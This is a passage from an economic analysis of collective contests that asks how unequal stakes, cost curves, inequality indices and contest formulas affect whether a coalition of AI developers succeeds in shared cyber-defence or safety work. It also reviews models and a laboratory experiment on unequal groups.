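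Nitzan and Ueda use the phrase to mean that, from the coalition's point of view, the member with the larger stake does too much of the work. At γ = 1 and α = 2, A's last unit of effort costs three times as much as B's, so the coalition could save money by moving some work from A to B, provided B agreed to do it.

In the strongest version, the member with more at stake ends up with a lower payoff than its partner. Suppose costs are linear, efforts add up, and the attacker has a stake of 8. If A and B have stakes of 5 and 3, A does all the work and has an expected payoff of 0.74, while B gets 1.15 without contributing. If their stakes are 6 and 2, A still does all the work but has the higher payoff, 1.10 against 0.86. Nitzan and Ueda call this reversal normal under linear costs, unless the highest stake is far above the others, and impossible if marginal costs rise fast enough. When efforts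 add up in the contest used here, α = 2 is enough to rule it out. With stakes of 5 and 3, A then gets 2.11 and B gets 1.36.

*Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* (2013), an earlier paper by the same two economists, finds that when a contest is hard enough for a group, many members do worse the larger their stake is. A developer in such a contest would have reason to understate its stake.

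Contributing less does not show that smaller members are doing anything wrong. Olson and Zeckhauser insist that their model supports no moral conclusion, since large and small allies both follow their own interests. They expected American appeals for "fair" shares to cause resentment without changing what anyone paid.

### High ranks in conflicts between groups

Biologists have found a similar pattern in models of evolution. *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict* (Gavrilets and Fortunato, 2014) models many groups of animals or early humans that compete for resources. A group's chance of surviving depends on its members' total effort. High-ranking members take larger shares of whatever the group wins, and every unit of effort reduces a member's fertility by the same amount. Each rank's effort evolves over many generations, and no one can punish a member for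 contributing too little.

High-ranking members evolve to contribute the most, and those whose share of the winnings falls below a threshold contribute nothing. In a two-member group, for one choice of benefit values, the lower-ranking member stops contributing when its share falls below a quarter. In simulated groups of eight with strong inequality, only the top three ranks contribute substantially. The paper finds similar behaviour when members share the winnings equally but fighting is less of a burden for some.

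Baik's model would leave only one of those three ranks active. The difference comes partly from how Gavrilets and Fortunato measure a member's success, as the group's chance of surviving multiplied by the member's fertility relative to its group's average. Each unit of effort reduces a member's fertility by the same amount, but this is a larger proportional loss for a member that has already given up a lot of fertility.

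Among the members that contribute, those with larger shares of the winnings have lower fertility, because their extra effort reduces it by more than their extra reward raises it. They would not do better by giving less, since their groups would then lose more often to groups whose high-ranking members had kept up their efforts, so their behaviour only looks like altruism. The reversal of payoffs is therefore stable in this model. The finding comes from equations and simulations rather than observed conflicts, and it concerns inherited behaviour, whereas a company that noticed its partners doing better could renegotiate or leave.

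### What developers' costs look like

How unequal AI developers' contributions should be depends heavily on α. Without published cost curves, analysts have to infer α from what a developer contributes.

The cost of contributing cash is nearly linear, since the millionth dollar costs a rich company about as much as the first. A pooled research fund therefore meets the conditions for Baik's result, which are linear costs and efforts that add up. We would expect one large donor and several token ones, and this pattern would not by itself show that the smaller donors were indifferent to the problem.

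The cost of contributing spare computing credits is also low and nearly linear until the spare capacity runs out. The cost of each further hour then jumps, because the computing has to be taken from paying customers or from training the next model. Olson and Zeckhauser mention cost curves with such sharp kinks as an exception to their theory. Each developer may give exactly up to its kink, in which case contributions reflect developers' idle capacity rather than their stakes.

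When a developer takes computing power from its products, it can start with the least valuable uses, so each additional unit costs it more. The same is true of scarce specialists. The first security engineer it lends may be between projects, while the tenth may have to leave a product launch. Olson and Zeckhauser expected costs to rise this way for ground forces as countries called up a larger share of their people, and they thought this would keep small allies' contributions above the very low level that constant costs imply. For developers, costs should rise most steeply in the short run, because a firm can hire and train more engineers over a few years.

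Some contributions cost less per unit as a developer makes more of them. Training a model that can find software flaws is very expensive, but once it exists, giving another partner access costs little beyond the computing power that partner uses. The effort rule above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each unit costs at least as much as the one before. A developer that has already trained such a model for commercial reasons can make a large contribution at little extra cost, and counting the full training cost would greatly overstate what it gave up for the coalition.

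The table also assumes that A and B face the same cost curve, which is unlikely if one firm is much larger. Suppose A has three times B's stake and three times its staff, and that lending the same fraction of their staff is equally disruptive for both. With α = 2 and efforts that add up, A's share of the effort then rises from 75% to 90%, and its share of the cost from 90% to 96%. Rising costs even out contributions much less when the member with the most at stake also has the most staff.

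## When inequality raises a coalition's chance of success and when it lowers it

The member with more at stake usually contributes more. Moving stakes from B to A makes A work harder and B work less, so the coalition becomes more likely to succeed only if A's extra effort adds more to their combined impact than B's lost effort takes away. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages found that, for a group defending its members' incomes against one outside threat, inequality raises the chance of success when α is below 2γ, lowers it when α is above 2γ, and has no effect when α equals 2γ.

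### Where the threshold comes from

In the model, members differ only in income and do not dispute who owns what. The members and the threat all face the same cost curve, x^α/α. Efforts can combine in any way from a simple sum to the weakest link, so γ is at most 1. The group's total income is fixed, so a more equal group divides the same total more evenly.

The threshold follows from the effort rule derived earlier, x_i^(α−γ) = K·y_i, where K = R·h^(1−γ)/(h + R)².

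1. Let θ = γ/(α−γ). Raising both sides of the rule to the power θ gives x_i^γ = K^θ·y_i^θ.
2. Adding this up over the members and raising the total to the power 1/γ gives the coalition's impact, h = K^(1/(α−γ))·(sum of y^θ)^(1/γ).
3. Substituting for K and rearranging gives h^(α−1)·(h + R)² = R·M, where M = (sum of y^θ)^(1/θ).

The left side of the last equation grows with h, so anything that raises M raises the chance of success. M is the coalition's effective stake, meaning the stake with which a single member would achieve the same impact alone.

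Suppose the total stake is 8. If θ = 2, stakes of 4 and 4 give a sum of 4² + 4² = 32, while stakes of 6 and 2 give 6² + 2² = 40, so the unequal pair is stronger. If θ = 0.5, the sums are √4 + √4 = 4 and √6 + √2 ≈ 3.86, so the equal pair is stronger. If θ = 1, both sums are 8. The threshold is therefore α = 2γ, because θ is greater than 1 exactly when α is less than 2γ. When γ is negative, θ is also negative, and equal stakes are again best.

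With additive efforts, the effect of moving stake from B to A depends on how effort responds to stake. At α = 2 each member's effort is proportional to its stake, so A's effort rises by as much as B's falls. At α = 1.5 effort rises with the square of the stake, and A's increase is larger than B's cut. At α = 3 effort rises only with the square root of the stake, and B's cut is larger than A's increase. Complementarity also makes inequality less favourable to the coalition's chance of success, because A's extra effort achieves less when B is doing less.

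Inequality can therefore help only under fairly narrow conditions. It never helps when γ is 0.5 or lower, however easy further effort is, because α is at least 1. It also never helps when α is 2 or more, however easily one member's effort replaces another's, because γ is at most 1. A pooled research fund meets the conditions. Lending scarce security engineers may not, even if their work is additive, because α could easily exceed 2.

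The threat in the paper chooses its own effort, but this does not change the threshold. Combining the threat's best response with the equation in step 3 gives (h/R)^α = M/Y, where Y is the group's total income, so the odds of success still rise with M. With additive efforts and quadratic costs, M equals Y and the group wins exactly half the time, however its members divide the income.

### How much difference it makes

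The table shows the chance of success against a fixed hazard of R = 1 when two members divide a total stake of 8. Figures are comparable only within a row, because α and γ also change how much a unit of effort costs and achieves.

| How efforts combine | α | Stakes 4 and 4 | Stakes 6 and 2 | Stakes 8 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 1) | 1 | 50.0% | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| Sum (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 55.6% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
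| Sum (γ = 1) | 2 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Sum (γ = 1) | 3 | 61.0% | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Complements (γ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 69.3% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

In every row but the first, moving from equal stakes to a three-to-one split changes the chance of success by less than two percentage points. At α = 1.5 with additive efforts, the effective stake M rises by 12%, but impact rises by only 7%, because each further unit of impact improves the odds by less and is harder to produce. That increase in impact adds 1.7 points to the probability of success. Weakening the hazard by 10% adds about 2.3 points at α = 2, so a coalition of two might do better to reduce the hazard than to redistribute stakes.

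The differences remain small when an attacker responds. With additive efforts at α = 1.5, the unequal pair succeeds 46.1% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the equal pair. At α = 3, the unequal pair succeeds 55.2% of the time and the equal pair 55.8%.

Inequality matters much more in two extreme cases. With linear costs and additive efforts, only the highest stake counts, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds 9 percentage points to the chance of success. Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest stake counts. At α = 1.5, cutting it from 4 to 2 lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 38%, even if the members settle on the highest effort that both will accept.

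Coalition size matters too. Suppose ten members, rather than two, divide the total stake of 8 and their efforts add up. At α = 1.5, they succeed 42.0% of the time if each holds 0.8, and 52.2% of the time if one holds 4.4 and the others hold 0.4 each. At α = 3, the figures are 71.7% and 70.0%. Therefore, a coalition with one dominant member and many small ones can gain a lot from inequality when costs are nearly linear, and it loses little when they are steep.

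Cubel and Sanchez-Pages find that if a group grows while its relative distribution of income stays the same, its chance of winning rises only when costs are steep enough that α is above 2. Spreading the same stakes over more members weakens everyone's motive to contribute, and the benefit of having more people to share the work outweighs this only when costs rise steeply.

The impact function is the rescaled version described earlier, in which an equal split has the same impact at every γ. The scaling factor depends only on γ and the number of members, so it makes rows with different γ comparable without changing which distribution is better. At α = 1.5, the equal pair succeeds 55.6% of the time at every γ. The pair with stakes of 6 and 2 succeeds 57.2% of the time at γ = 1, 54.5% at γ = 0.5 and 52.3% at γ = −1.

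### Cost curves of other shapes

Real costs need not follow a power curve, and *Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* covers more general curves. When efforts add up, equal stakes give a group its best chance of winning if marginal cost starts from zero and is convex, meaning that the cost of one more unit rises at an increasing rate. The third derivative of the cost function is then positive. For the power curve x^α/α, the third derivative is (α−1)(α−2)·x^(α−3), which is negative when α is between 1 and 2, zero at 2 and positive above it, so the threshold is again α = 2.

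The condition follows from how each member chooses its effort. With additive efforts, a member works until its marginal cost equals K times its stake. If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, each further unit of stake adds less effort than the last. Moving a unit of stake from the member with more to the member with less then raises their total effort.

The requirement that marginal cost start from zero also matters. The paper finds that if a contest is hard enough for a group, unequal stakes can improve its chances, and concentrating the whole stake in one member then works best. This can happen when even the smallest contribution has a noticeable cost per unit, as when a firm that lends an engineer pays wages from the first hour.

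With the same members and the same cost curve, inequality may help a coalition when the threat is almost too strong to be worth resisting, and hurt it when the members have more to defend. Suppose each member's marginal cost is the convex function 1 + x² and the hazard is fixed at R = 5. If two members each have a stake of 4, the first small effort gains each of them 0.8 per unit, which is less than the marginal cost of 1, so neither contributes and the coalition fails. If the stakes are 6 and 2, the member with the larger stake gains 1.2 per unit at first. It contributes about 0.28, which gives the coalition a 5% chance of success. If all stakes are ten times larger, every member contributes in both cases, and the equal pair has a 37.1% chance of success, against 35.8% for the unequal pair.

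### Success and welfare

A higher chance of success may not make the members better off, because the effort itself reduces their payoffs. The next table shows the two members' combined payoff when efforts add up and R = 1.

| α | Combined payoff with stakes of 4 and 4 | Combined payoff with stakes of 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| 1.5 | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 4.47 |

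At α = 1.5 the unequal pair succeeds more often but has a lower combined payoff. The same is true for every α between about 1.2 and 2 in this example. Below that range inequality raises both the chance of success and the combined payoff, and above it inequality lowers both.

Nitzan and Ueda (2014), in *Cost Sharing in Collective Contests*, explain the loss by comparing a group to a firm with several factories, which minimises its costs only if producing one more unit costs the same at every factory. Members with different stakes stop adding effort at different marginal costs, so at α = 1.5 the pair's total effort costs 25% more than it would if they divided it evenly.

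*Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (Ray, Baland and Dagnelie, 2007) studies this kind of welfare directly. In its model, a group works on a project and divides the output by shares fixed in advance, as when farmers maintain an irrigation channel and each benefits in proportion to his land. The group has no opponent, and its output is a power function of combined effort rather than a probability. The paper compares distributions of shares by their surplus, which is total output minus the cost of everyone's effort.

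With linear costs, equal shares maximise the surplus whenever the elasticity of substitution is 2 or lower (γ ≤ 0.5). In that range, every shift towards equality raises the surplus, even when efforts are far from perfect complements. If costs rise as effort to the power α, the paper's algebra extends the range to γ ≤ α/2, so the boundary is again the line α = 2γ. At α = 1.5, for example, equal shares are best up to an elasticity of 4. One sentence in the paper states that the elasticity threshold falls below 2, but the algebra and the summary both imply that the range widens.

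On the other side of the line, any move away from equality raises the chance of success in the contest. In the joint project, equality is no longer best for some group sizes but may still be best for others. For example, if the elasticity is 2.5, costs are linear and output rises with the square root of combined effort, two members do best with equal shares. In a group of ten, however, equal shares produce a surplus about 26% lower than if two members split the output and the other eight received nothing.

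Olson's case, in which one member should have everything, is rarer. In simulations by Ray and colleagues, it arose only when the elasticity was around 3 or higher, depending on how quickly returns diminished. At somewhat lower elasticities, the best arrangement was usually a small group with equal shares, or sometimes an unequal pair. Ray and colleagues also prove that no distribution with four or more different shares can be best. This makes it hard to justify many different sizes of stake on these grounds, even where some inequality helps.

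A sum of payoffs also does not show who gains. At α = 1.5, moving from equal stakes to 6 and 2 raises A's payoff from 1.89 to 2.55 and cuts B's from 1.89 to 1.11. In *Effort Complementarity and Sharing Rules in Group Contests*, Konishi and Kobayashi find conditions under which giving the entire prize to one member maximises the group's chance of winning, although every member, including the one who receives it, would strictly prefer an equal division. This can happen only if efforts are complementary.

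In the contest used here, giving one member the whole stake can raise the chance of success yet leave that member worse off than if it split the stake equally with a partner. This happens when costs are linear, γ = 0.51 and R = 6, so that the hazard is strong relative to a total stake of 8. A member that holds the whole stake works alone and succeeds 13.4% of the time, for a payoff of 0.14. Two members with stakes of 4 succeed 12.2% of the time, but each has a payoff of 0.27. The sole holder has twice as much to win, but without a partner it must work so hard that its payoff is lower.

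### If the assumptions fail

All of these results hold the total stake constant, but real coalitions often become unequal because one member grows. If A's stake rises from 4 to 6 while B's stays at 4, the coalition becomes more unequal, but A also has more reason to contribute. At α = 3 with additive efforts, the coalition's chance of success against the fixed hazard rises from 61.0% to 62.5%, even though α is above 2γ. Anyone who observed only the inequality and the outcome might conclude that inequality had helped. Against an attacker, who also has more to win when A's stake grows, the chance of success falls from 55.8% to 55.7%.

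Equal ability is a stronger assumption. If a unit of effort costs B three times as much as it costs A, B behaves as if its stake were a third of its real size. At α = 3, the coalition then succeeds 57.4% of the time with equal stakes, 57.9% if A has 6 and B has 2, and 55.6% if those stakes are reversed. In this example, a three-to-one split in A's favour gives the highest chance of success. A coalition may therefore be more likely to succeed when its most able developer also has the most to lose, even if the threshold condition favours equality.

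Differences in ability also don't create the inefficiency that differences in stakes do. Nitzan and Ueda consider a group whose members have the same stake but different costs of effort. The abler members do more of the work, and everyone stops at the same marginal cost, which is the most efficient way to divide the work. Whether an uneven division of effort is wasteful therefore depends on what caused it.

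The members in these models also decide independently how much to give. If a manager could choose everyone's effort to maximise the combined payoff, the coalition's chance of success would depend on the total stake, however it was distributed. Most coalitions fall between independent choice and central control. In the main model of *Cost Sharing in Collective Contests*, members choose their own efforts, but each group has a leader who decides beforehand what fraction of the costs the members will split equally.

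Some cost sharing is always worthwhile in that model. The leader has members share all costs if their stakes are equal, but usually only part of them if their stakes are unequal. Sharing costs makes everyone work harder, but it also widens the gap between members' marginal costs, so each increase in effort becomes more wasteful. With quadratic costs, the best fraction of costs to share is 75% for two members with stakes of 6 and 2, and about 44% for stakes of 7 and 1.

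This changes the result at α = 2, where the distribution of stakes made no difference. With the best cost-sharing rule for each pair, the equal pair's chance of success rises from 58.2% to 65.5%, but the unequal pair's rises only to 63.3%. Equality thus has an advantage in a partly coordinated coalition that it lacks when members act alone. (With some cost sharing, developers whose stakes differ widely would also have more to argue about, since the rule moves money from the members that do less to those that do more.)

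Finally, the threshold assumes that every bit of effort helps, but some projects have a minimum size. A shared test facility, for example, needs enough hardware to run the largest models. Let α = 2 and R = 1, and suppose that efforts add up but have no effect unless they total at least 3. Two members with stakes of 4 could each give 1.5 and both gain. But neither would supply all the effort alone, so if each expects the other to give nothing, neither contributes. With stakes of 7 for A and 1 for B, A would go ahead even without B, so they cannot end up both giving nothing.

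If the minimum is 5, the equal pair has the advantage instead, because its members can each give 2.5 and still come out ahead. With stakes of 7 and 1, A would give at most 3.4 and B at most 1.3 before they were better off abandoning the project, so their combined maximum of 4.7 falls short. A dominant member therefore helps start projects whose minimum it can meet alone, but a project with a higher minimum may need partners with nearly as much at stake.

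## How the choice of inequality measure and contest formula changes the answer

Most of the examples so far had two members and a fixed total stake. In these cases, the larger member's share alone shows how unequal the pair is, and any reasonable measure ranks the pairs in the same order. With three or more members, the ranking can depend on the measure, and two coalitions with the same inequality score can have different chances of success.

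### Lorenz curves, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index

A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by each fraction of the members, counting up from the smallest stake. If three members have stakes of 2, 5 and 5, the lowest third holds 17% of the total and the lowest two-thirds hold 58%. If the stakes were equal, the figures would be 33% and 67%, and the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

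The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags below that line. UN DESA, the United Nations department for economic and social affairs, defines it as the area between the line and the curve, divided by the whole area under the line. For m members with an average stake of ȳ, this equals

G = (sum of |y_i − y_j| over all i and j) / (2m²·ȳ)

For stakes of 2, 5 and 5, the gaps between pairs of members are 3, 3 and 0. The formula counts each gap twice, so G = 12/72 = 1/6. The highest possible Gini for a coalition of m members is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two members and 0.67 for three, so a small coalition's Gini is not comparable with a country's.

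In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed an index with an adjustable parameter, ε:

A = 1 − y_ε/ȳ, where y_ε = [(y_1^(1−ε) + … + y_m^(1−ε))/m]^(1/(1−ε))

Here y_ε is the equal stake per member that would be worth as much as the actual, unequal distribution. At ε = 1 it is the geometric mean. A higher ε gives more weight to smaller stakes, and as ε approaches infinity only the smallest stake matters. Atkinson meant ε to express an ethical judgement about how much a society should dislike inequality.

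### How the contest sets the parameter

In a contest, the way efforts combine and the way costs rise determine ε. The coalition's effective stake, M = (sum of y^θ)^(1/θ), has the same form as y_ε, with θ in place of 1 − ε. Setting ε = 1 − θ gives

M = m^(1/θ)·ȳ·(1 − A)

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages use this link to write a coalition's chance of winning in terms of the Atkinson index. If the number of members and the total stake are fixed, a coalition with a higher index is less likely to win. With additive efforts and α = 3, θ is 0.5, so ε is also 0.5 and the index for stakes of 2, 5 and 5 is 0.038. Inequality therefore lowers this coalition's chance of winning as much as losing 3.8% of its total stake would.

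With additive efforts, ε approaches 1 as costs become steeper. Strong complementarity moves ε towards 2. When α = 2γ, ε and the index are both zero, whatever the distribution. When θ is above 1, ε is negative and concentrating stakes raises y_ε. The formula for M still holds, but economists who measure inequality exclude negative values of ε because these would imply a preference for inequality.

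The weakest-link case has many equilibria. In the best one, only the smallest stake matters, which would require an infinite ε. As γ falls without limit, the formula instead approaches an equilibrium in which members contribute more cautiously, and ε is 2.

### Two coalitions with the same Gini

A coalition with stakes of 2, 5 and 5 has the same total (12), Gini (1/6) and standard deviation as one with stakes of 3, 3 and 6. But their Lorenz curves cross, because the lowest third holds more in the second coalition (25% against 17%) and the lowest two-thirds hold less (50% against 58%). If one curve lay above the other throughout, the Gini and every Atkinson index with a positive ε would rank the same coalition as more equal, but when the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the measure.

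Suppose first that the numbers are efforts. The coalitions (3, 3, 6) and (2, 5, 5) have the same Gini coefficient, and they also have the same impact if efforts add up. But (3, 3, 6) has more impact under the weakest-link formula, which counts only the lowest effort (3 against 2), and under the best-shot formula, which counts only the highest (6 against 5).

If the numbers are stakes, the result depends on the cost of effort. With γ = 1 and α = 3, each member's effort is proportional to the square root of its stake. The square roots sum to 5.886 for stakes of 2, 5 and 5 and to 5.914 for stakes of 3, 3 and 6, so the second coalition is slightly more likely to succeed. The table shows the chance of success against a fixed hazard of R = 1 when members' efforts are summed.

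| Cost exponent | Stakes 4, 4, 4 | Stakes 2, 5, 5 | Stakes 3, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 50.0% | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| α = 1.75 | 60.9% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| α = 3 | 66.7% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

In a coalition with stakes of 3, 4 and 5, moving one unit from the lowest member to the middle one gives 2, 5 and 5, while moving one unit from the middle member to the highest gives 3, 3 and 6. Both moves raise the Gini by the same amount, because the Gini depends on members' ranks and each move is between members of adjacent rank. But the order of the two resulting coalitions changes twice as costs become steeper.

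When α is above 2, moving stakes upward makes success less likely, especially if the move is among members with small stakes. Between 1.5 and 2 it makes success more likely, again with a larger effect among small stakes, which favours stakes of 2, 5 and 5. Below 1.5 it helps most among members with large stakes. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages prove the general version, in which the turning points are ε = 0 and ε = −1. Except when costs are linear, though, the differences in the table are too small to matter in practice.

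Coalition size creates a further problem, because a coalition with many nominal partners can look extremely unequal without being any weaker. If two partners with no stake join a pair with stakes of 6 and 2, the Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 rises from 0.07 to 0.53. But the new partners contribute nothing, so at α = 3 the coalition still succeeds 60.4% of the time.

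### When the gap between the sides decides

All of these results use Tullock's lottery, in which only the ratio of the two sides' impacts matters. A coalition with an impact of 2 against a threat of 1 succeeds 67% of the time, but one with 102 against 101 succeeds barely more than half the time. In a difference-form contest the chance of success depends on the absolute gap, so these two coalitions would do equally well. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the lottery with the formula

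p = 1/(1 + e^(k(R−h)))

where k determines how much each unit of the gap matters. In the lottery, a side that makes no effort loses for certain if its opponent makes any effort at all. Under the difference formula it keeps some chance. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The side with more to gain spends about 66, while the other does best by spending nothing and still wins 6.7% of the time.

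*Difference-form group contests* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2022) extends this kind of contest to groups. With two sides, the formula is p = 1/2 + (h − R)/2, with p kept between 0 and 1, so a lead of 1 guarantees victory. If efforts are substitutes, a group's impact is a constant, β, times its members' average effort. The cost of effort x is (e^(φx) − 1)/φ, where φ sets how fast the cost of additional effort rises. As long as both sides have some chance of winning, a member decides as follows.

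1. One more unit of effort raises the group's impact by β/m and its chance of success by β/(2m).
2. That is worth β·y_i/(2m) to the member, regardless of what anyone else does.
3. The extra unit costs e^(φx_i), which is 1 for the first small amount.
4. The member therefore gives nothing unless its stake exceeds T = 2m/β. Above that level it gives ln(y_i/T)/φ.

The group's impact is β/φ times the average of ln(y_i/T), where T is the activity threshold and members below it count as zero. This average is a modified Watts index, a measure of poverty. The World Bank calculates the standard index by adding up ln(poverty line/income) for everyone below the poverty line and dividing by the whole population. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages reverse it to measure how far members are above a line, and call the result an affluence index.

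Suppose β = φ = 2 and two members share a total stake of 8, so that T = 2. The threat has a fixed strength of R = 0.5.

| Stakes of A and B | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 59.7% |
| 5 and 3 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 58.0% |
| 6 and 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 56.3% |
| 8 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 59.7% |

While both members are active, inequality lowers the chance of success. Effort rises with the logarithm of the stake, so moving a unit of stake from B to A raises A's effort by less than it lowers B's. Once B has stopped contributing, its remaining stake produces no effort, so moving that stake to A raises the chance of success. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages prove both results for groups with additive efforts. They write at one point that moving stakes from smaller to larger members can never help, but their second result implies that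 it can when the smaller member is inactive.

The threshold can also reverse the ranking of the two coalitions with equal Ginis. If T is 1, every member is active and the coalition with 3, 3 and 6 has more impact. If T is 3, the coalition with 2, 5 and 5 has more impact, because it has two active members and the other has only one.

These results depend heavily on the cost curve. If we keep the difference formula but add members' efforts together and set the cost of effort x at x^α/α, each member gives (y_i/2)^(1/(α−1)), and inequality again helps when α is below 2. At α = 1.5 and R = 0.5, a pair with stakes of 1 and 1 succeeds 50% of the time, and a pair with stakes of 1.5 and 0.5 succeeds 56% of the time. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also attribute part of their result to rising costs. Inequality is therefore not always harmful when the gap between the sides decides the outcome.

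Averaging efforts is a questionable assumption for many coalitions of developers, because doubling the number of members then doubles the stake each one needs before it will contribute. That would make little sense for a joint search for software flaws, where a new partner doesn't make anyone else's search less productive.

### Cyber defence and technical safety research

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit conflicts on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form fitted better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. Much of cyber defence meets his conditions for the difference form. Offline backups are a refuge, attackers often don't know what a network contains, and a criminal group has time to exploit only some of the firms it could enter. A firm that does nothing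 may therefore escape harm, which the lottery rules out.

But the lottery formula can be exactly right for cyber contests that are races. Suppose attackers and defenders search for the same flaw, and each side's chance of finding it in the next hour is constant and proportional to its impact. The defenders then find it first with probability h/(h + R). The difference form is more natural for an attack that floods a website with traffic, because the outcome depends on whether the traffic exceeds the site's capacity, and by how much. So no single formula is correct for a coalition that does both kinds of work.

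For a technical safety problem with no opponent, R is fixed, so either formula is a curve that links research effort to the chance of success. In the lottery, each unit of effort adds less than the one before. Hirshleifer's curve is S-shaped, so each unit adds more than the one before until h reaches R. This shape suits a problem that researchers will solve only once they have done enough work, when nobody knows exactly how much is enough. It also gives some chance of success with no effort, which is appropriate if the problem might turn out not to exist.

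The choice of curve affects how to interpret slow progress. On the S-shaped curve, a contribution far below R achieves almost nothing alone but may be valuable if others bring the total close to R. On the lottery's curve, a small contribution is most valuable when nobody else has contributed.

### What to count as a contribution

IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality*, a guide to the common indices, says that choosing what to measure is as important as choosing an index. A population can be more unequal in wealth than in income, or the reverse, and a coalition of developers may likewise show different levels of inequality in money, computing power and staff. The table compares three imaginary developers with annual revenues of $40 billion, $5 billion and $0.5 billion. All the figures are invented.

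| Contribution in one year | Large | Medium | Small | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million | $40 million | $10 million | 0.40 |
| Money as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Computing power (million chip-hours) | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Staff lent | 20 | 15 | 40 | 0.22 |
| Serious flaws repaired | 150 | 300 | 90 | 0.26 |

Large gives the most money and Small the least, but dividing contributions by revenue reverses the order. The Gini hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on which developer gives which amount. Even if each developer gave 0.5% of its revenue, the Gini would be zero for percentages and 0.58 for dollars.

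Whether a member gives more than its share also depends on its stake. Large gives 67% of the money and has 88% of the combined revenue, so it gives less than its share if stakes are proportional to revenue. It gives twice its share if all three members would lose equally from a successful attack. Revenue is a poor guide to stakes when a small firm depends heavily on the software under attack. It can also mislead when firms grow quickly, because a developer whose revenue doubles will appear to halve its contribution relative to revenue even if it gives the same amount.

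Amounts of computing power and staff are more useful than dollar values for finding out what limits a coalition. If repairs are waiting for engineers, Small's 40 people may matter more than Large's $100 million, at least until somebody can hire more. Dollar values can hide this, particularly when a developer values donated computing at list price even though the chips would otherwise have been idle. Adding the rows together would count some contributions twice if the money paid for the computing power or the staff.

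Results are closest to what the impact function requires, but they are hard to credit to one member. For example, Medium may have repaired 300 flaws because Large's model found them. Counts also depend on how many flaws existed, and a developer can raise its count by choosing easy ones. Even without these problems, adding up members' results would be misleading for a weakest-link task.

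## Laboratory tests of unequal groups

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem with the records of real coalitions, because economists can assign stakes and abilities at random and pay people according to the contest's rules. Most experiments on group contests have used identical members, but a few have made members unequal.

### Equal pairs against unequal pairs

The most direct test of whether inequality helps when costs rise slowly is Ma and Trevisan's (2023) working paper, *An Experiment on Inequality within Groups in Contest*. In the experiment, 168 people at the University of Edinburgh competed in pairs for a prize of 1,000 points. Efforts within a pair were added together, and Tullock's lottery decided the winner. An effort of x cost a member 10x^1.2 points divided by the member's ability. So γ was 1 and α was 1.2. Because α was well below the threshold of 2, unequal pairs should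 have had the advantage.

One pair was always equal, with both members having an ability of 2 and getting half the prize, and it faced one of three kinds of unequal pair. Each participant took part in only one of these arrangements and kept the same role for 30 rounds, but was randomly matched with a new partner and new opponents every round.

| The unequal pair | Predicted efforts (equal, unequal) | Observed efforts (equal, unequal) | Unequal pair's predicted chance | Unequal pair's observed chance |
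|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities 3 and 1, prize split 50/50 | 14.0, 17.1 | 37.3, 35.3 | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Abilities 2 and 2, prize split 75/25 | 14.0, 17.1 | 32.3, 35.8 | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Abilities 3 and 1, with 75% for the abler member | 13.2, 23.1 | 31.0, 42.2 | 63.6% | 57.8% |

Unequal ability gave no advantage. The small gap in effort could easily be chance (p = 0.38, where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if both kinds of pair behaved alike). The other two gaps were significant, with p below 0.01. The advantage from unequal prize shares took time to appear. In the fitted trends, the unequal pair was about 2 units behind in the first round and 9 ahead in the last. When the more able member also had the larger share, the lead grew from 5 units to almost 18.

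These tests have fewer independent observations than the 780 to 900 pair efforts recorded per arrangement, because each arrangement ran in only four sessions and the 12 or 16 people in a session kept meeting one another.

In theory, ability and prize share are interchangeable, because a member's effort depends on their product. Ma and Trevisan suggest that people respond more strongly to a bigger reward than to greater ability. The favoured members' efforts support this, rising over the rounds when the prize was unequal but staying roughly flat when only ability was. But the unequal pairs' average effort was almost the same in both arrangements (35.3 and 35.8). The equal pairs they faced differed more, averaging 37.3 in one arrangement and 32.3 in the other. Different people took part in each arrangement, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between the participants.

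Multiplying ability by prize share also explains why combining the two inequalities worked best. The product is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for a member of the equal pair, 1.5 for a member favoured in one respect, and 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 for a member favoured in both. The member favoured in both could add effort most easily and had the most to gain from it. That member gave 35.1 units, against about 25 or 26 for members favoured in only one respect, while the weaker partner gave only 2 or 3 units less than in the other arrangements.

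This was also the only arrangement in which the unequal pair earned more than its opponents (817 points against 736). With unequal prize shares alone, the unequal pair won slightly more often but earned less (770 against 794), because one member put in most of the effort at a rising cost. No arrangement gave the larger share to the less able member, so we don't know how much that would have hurt the pair.

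### Why almost everyone gave too much

At α = 1.2, a member's predicted effort rises with the fifth power of ability times prize share. A member with a threefold advantage over its partner should give 243 times as much. The actual ratio was 2.8 when the advantage was in ability and 2.4 when it was in prize share. Weaker members gave between 7 and 10 units, compared with a predicted 0.1 or less.

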